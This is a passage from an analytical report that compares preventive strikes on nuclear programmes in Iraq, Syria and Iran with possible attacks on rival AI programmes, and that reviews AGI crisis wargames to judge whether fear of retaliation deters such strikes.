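Some of Begin's intelligence chiefs opposed the raid. They worried more about the new peace treaty with Egypt and relations with Washington than about Iraqi bombs falling on Israel. Iraq could do little in reply because it was fighting Iran, it had no border with Israel, and its missiles could not reach Tel Aviv. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and the United States briefly held back some fighter aircraft. Iraq did fire about 40 missiles at Israel ten years later, but mainly to draw Israel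 into the Gulf War and split the coalition fighting Iraq.

Scholars still dispute whether the raid on Osirak worked. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann cite two prominent sceptics, Dan Reiter and Richard Betts. Reiter puts "success" in quotation marks in the title of his article, and Betts calls his "The Osirak Fallacy".

Defenders of the Israeli raid argue that it delayed an Iraqi bomb by a decade. They point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Sceptics answer that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, and that French engineers worked at the site and international inspectors visited it. To make a bomb there, Iraq would have had to deceive both groups or expel them.

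The stronger evidence against the raid is that Iraq expanded its weapons effort afterwards. Before 1981 the effort was small and lacked clear direction. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who used Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret programme. According to a widely quoted estimate, the effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriching uranium, at sites Israel did not know about. Inspectors discovered the scale of this work only after the 1991 war, which had interrupted it.

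The Osirak strike therefore seems to have closed one slow route to a bomb and pushed Iraq to work harder on another. Nobody can say which effect was larger, because that depends on what Saddam would have done with an undamaged reactor. An attacker's estimate of *V* still has to include the chance that the rival will retaliate by rebuilding faster and in secret.

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was finishing a reactor near Deir ez-Zor, built with North Korean help and similar to North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush preferred diplomacy, partly because American intelligence agencies were sure that the site was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, and Syria did not rebuild it.

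In 2007, Syria could have hurt Israel far more than Iraq could in 1981. It had long-range missiles and chemical weapons, and its ally Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had fired thousands of rockets into Israel a year earlier. Israeli planners thought that President Bashar al-Assad would be less likely to retaliate if he could pretend that nothing important had happened, so Israel said nothing about the strike. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off intruding aircraft, and later claimed that the target was an unused military building. It then levelled the site and built over it.

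Silence suited both governments. Assad denied that Israel had destroyed a reactor, which let him ignore the raid. If he had admitted it, he would have had to explain why he had hidden the reactor from international inspectors, and he would probably have felt obliged to respond to the public humiliation. Israel did not confirm the raid until 2018.

Syria knew at once who had bombed it, but *q* stayed low because neither side told the public. A state that wants to avoid retaliation may therefore gain more from sparing its victim public embarrassment than from hiding its role.

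### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Fear of retaliation seems to have helped protect Iran for many years. When *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) examined whether strikes were likely, some people in Israel and the United States were already saying that force was an option if sanctions and diplomacy failed, but the strikes did not come until 2025. By 2012 the two countries had already tried sabotage with Stuxnet, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in an agreement that Donald Trump abandoned in 2018.

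By June 2025 an Israeli planner could expect to gain more and lose less by attacking Iran's nuclear programme than before. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and had enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Its ability to retaliate and to defend itself had also weakened. In 2024 Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed much of the group's arsenal, and that October it had damaged Iran's air defences.

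Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. Nine days later American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bunker-busting bombs on the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, while missiles hit a third site at Isfahan. Iran bombarded Israel for 12 days but fired only 14 missiles at American forces, all at an air base in Qatar and after giving warning. Nobody at the base died, and a ceasefire followed the next day.

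Iran's leaders probably hoped that a token reply would keep the United States out of a longer war. That was sensible, but it may have lowered American officials' estimate of *R* the next time they considered an attack.

Estimates of the setback varied. A leaked early report by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon settled on one to two years. These estimates measure different things, since rebuilding a large enrichment industry takes longer than making one crude bomb from uranium that survived. International inspectors could not confirm where the 60% uranium was after the strikes, and they still had not checked it by the end of 2025.

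The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the June strikes that Trump said had "obliterated" its main nuclear sites. The second war was much more damaging to the attackers than the first. It also had wider aims, including Iran's missiles and its government, so it does not prove that the nuclear programme had recovered, but it does mean that the first strikes had not made the attackers feel safe for long.

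This time the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, where it targeted Amazon's data centres among other sites, and it attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. American officials had feared this kind of retaliation for decades. Iran had refrained from it in June 2025, when its rulers could still protect themselves by showing restraint, but in 2026 they had much less to lose.

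The two Iranian cases are evidence against the simple claim that the threat of conventional retaliation deters preventive attacks. Israel attacked twice, knowing that missiles would hit its cities. North Korea's threat to Seoul deterred an American attack in 1994, but Iran's threat to Tel Aviv did not deter Israel in 2025, even though Iran's missiles could reach much further. One difference is that Israel could shoot down most of the missiles. Another is that Israeli leaders regarded an Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence, whereas American leaders in 1994 saw a North Korean bomb as a serious danger mainly to other people.

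### A statistical study of strikes and plans

Because seven cases chosen for their fame could mislead, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled a data set of every occasion between 1941 and 2000 when a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They tested statistically which features of the two countries were associated with an attack or serious consideration of one.

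They found that states are more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country's nuclear programme when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of that country getting the bomb. They feel more threatened when the two countries have a history of violent conflict, when the country building the bomb has a highly autocratic government, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverge widely. Sweden, a democracy, explored nuclear weapons during the Cold War and alarmed almost no one.

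Fuhrmann and Kreps write in a discussion paper that their findings challenge the argument that the prospect of military retaliation deters states from attacking nuclear programmes. International condemnation did not seem to deter them either. States were willing to accept "substantial costs" if they thought the other country's weapons would seriously endanger them. In this report's terms, differences in *V* explained the record better than differences in *qR*.

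If the result applied to AI, it would weaken the case that threats of retaliation deter strikes, but there are several reasons to give it less weight than its breadth suggests.

The study covers targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the worst retaliation an attacker had to fear was usually conventional. The data cannot show how attackers would have behaved if a target could have destroyed their cities.

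Some of the attacks also took place during wars. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1943 to hinder Germany's nuclear research, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. A country that is already bombing its enemy risks little extra retaliation by bombing a reactor too, just as Russia and Ukraine risked little by adding data centres to their targets.

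Counting plans together with attacks creates another difficulty, because fear of retaliation may mostly stop states from carrying out plans rather than from making them. Suppose that ten hostile programmes belong to countries that could retaliate heavily and ten to countries that could not. Rivals draw up serious plans against five programmes in each group, but carry out four of the plans against the weak countries and only one against the strong. Counting plans and attacks together gives five cases in each group, so retaliation seems to make no difference, even though the attacks alone differ by four to one. The United States made serious plans to attack the Chinese and North Korean programmes, but carried out neither.

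Finally, the countries best able to retaliate are often the ones that frighten their neighbours most. A large army raises both *R* and *V*. If the two effects are about equal, strong countries will be attacked no less often than weak ones, even if every attacker worries a great deal about retaliation.

The study is still good evidence that governments do not rule out an attack merely because it would bring some retaliation, and that the more they fear a programme, the more retaliation they will accept. A state that relies on conventional or cyber threats to protect its data centres should expect those threats to fail against a rival that fears its AI programme enough.

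### How AI programmes differ from nuclear ones

The best-known difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI has many uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between the two, reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon. A centrifuge hall that enriches uranium to 60% has almost no civilian purpose, whereas a data centre may be training a dangerous model in one building and running a hospital's booking system in the next.

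Private companies also own most AI facilities, so an attack on a large American site would hurt foreign shareholders and customers, some of them in the attacker's own country. The attack would also be impossible to hide, because millions of people notice within minutes when a big data centre goes offline. Assad could deny that he had lost a reactor because hardly anyone knew he had one. An attacker that uses missiles therefore cannot rely on the victim's silence to avoid retaliation, as happened in Syria. An attacker that ruins a training run still might, since a company may be as keen as Assad was to hide its loss.

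Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran had all signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade them to build nuclear weapons. This did not make attacks on them legal, but it weakened their claim to be innocent victims. No treaty forbids building AGI, so if the United States bombed China's data centres, China could present itself as the victim of aggression and would find it easier to win support for a heavy response.

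The essential parts of a nuclear programme are hard to make and impossible to copy. Iraq could not replace the Osirak reactor without another supplier like France. The uncertainty over what happened to Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium is the closest parallel in these cases to the problem of a hidden AI model. But Iran has only one such stock, which it can lose or an enemy can seize, whereas a company can keep copies of its best model in ten places at almost no cost. Rendall and colleagues therefore doubt that one state could eliminate another's AI programme at all.

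AI also advances faster than nuclear programmes. An estimated delay of one or two years was worth a great deal to the countries that attacked Iran, which had been enriching uranium for nearly two decades. By the earlier calculation, an attack on American AI would have to destroy about 90% of its computing power and cripple construction to cause a delay that long. But a short delay is worth more in a fast race. Six months would have mattered little in Iraq's programme, but Chinese models are now about six months behind the best American ones.

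Reactors also gave attackers a deadline. Israel struck both Osirak and the Syrian reactor before they started up, partly to avoid spreading radioactive material. An AI programme has no similar point after which bombing it would do much more harm to bystanders. An attacker is therefore under less pressure to act by a particular date, but its leaders also have a harder time agreeing when to strike.

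The most important difference for retaliation is that the United States and China already have nuclear weapons, whereas preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are meant to stop the target from getting them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that some scholars expect nuclear weapons to promote peace by raising the costs of armed conflict. If they are right, the opportunity for a preventive attack ends once the target has the bomb, and both countries have had it since the 1960s. In the table, the target already had the bomb when the Soviet Union considered a strike in 1969 and possibly when the United States did in 1994, and neither went ahead.

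However, leaders may fear AGI more than they feared a few nuclear weapons. The State Department's planners argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, and they were largely right. Nobody could make the same argument to a president convinced that a rival's AGI would bring a decisive advantage. No state in the nuclear record had to choose between certain nuclear retaliation and what it saw as permanent defeat.

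### Exercises about a crisis over AGI

Because history has no such case, researchers have simulated one. According to RAND, its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. The players consider options their staffs have prepared and recommend what the president should do.

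Rich Girven, who works on the series, reported that his team had run 52 of the two-hour exercises using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. He counted more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per session.

The scenario closest to this report's subject is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes its two turns. In the first, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

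Most measures that players favoured would have helped American companies go faster. They often called for more investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, since both China's timetable and the company's announcement might have been wrong.

Players disagreed about how far to go against China. Some options might help American AI but make a crisis or war with China more likely, and how seriously players took them depended on how much they thought a country would gain by reaching AGI first. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were ready to bypass the government's usual procedures to get it in time. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to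 counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

The main findings don't suggest that the players were divided chiefly by fear of Chinese missiles or cyberattacks. They appear to have considered the risk of instability, but to have given it less weight the more valuable they thought AGI was. This agrees with Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings on nuclear programmes. In both cases, the size of the perceived threat seems to matter more than the consequences of acting against it.

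But Two Moonshots is a weak test of retaliation because China never responds to the players' recommendations. Whatever they recommend in the first turn, the second brings news about an American company. A player who proposes sabotaging Chinese data centres does not then have to deal with a blackout in Chicago or the loss of an air base on Guam. Players who have not experienced retaliation may underestimate it, or may imagine something worse than China would do.

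Girven announced that a later report would cover Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series, so Two Moonshots was the first with published results. A cyber crisis would be a useful complement, because players in Two Moonshots did not have to decide how to respond to an attack of uncertain origin.

*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, a 2026 report listed on RAND's publications page for Abby Doll, introduces a game called Breakwater. It focuses more directly on instability between the two countries than the earlier Two Moonshots, whose players spent much of their time on how to help American companies. Breakwater is new, and the report presents only what its subtitle calls "initial observations".

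An older game, Intelligence Rising, gives more reason to worry. Its teams usually represent four actors in the AI race, including governments such as those of the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers had grown more concerned about this over the years. They also found that disrupting chip supplies slowed AI without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

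Fear of retaliation evidently did not always restrain those players. The finding is modest because "sometimes" could mean a few games out of dozens, and players do not suffer the consequences of starting a war in a board game. Some people also take more risks in a game than they would in government because they find war more entertaining than a stalemate.

Small samples limit what all these exercises can show. If real officials in the Two Moonshots crisis would recommend an attack one time in ten, six runs would still have a 53% chance of producing no such recommendation. Yet a one-in-ten chance of war between nuclear powers would be alarming. RAND's 52 runs do not solve this problem, because they are spread over nine scenarios, with an average of fewer than six runs each.

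The outcome of a crisis exercise depends as much on its designers' choices as on its players'. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The designers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. For the third round, the designers kept the weapons the same but told one side that it had to settle the dispute on its own terms. A designer who instructs players to "prevent China from reaching AGI first" has partly decided whether they will attack.

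Girven says the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". They may serve that goal well even if they are poor evidence about deterrence, because an official who has argued for two hours about whether a company has really built AGI is better prepared to have that argument in a real crisis.

The exercise that CNAS recommends on American intervention against China's AI programme could test retaliation more directly. It would need a team of China specialists who were free to respond to each American move, and enough rounds for the Americans to deal with the consequences. The designers could also run two versions that differed only in whether China had said beforehand how it would answer an attack on its data centres. If American teams chose force equally often in both, that would be a reason to doubt the value of such warnings. Washington would have to decide whether to publish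 the results, since Beijing would study them for clues to American intentions.
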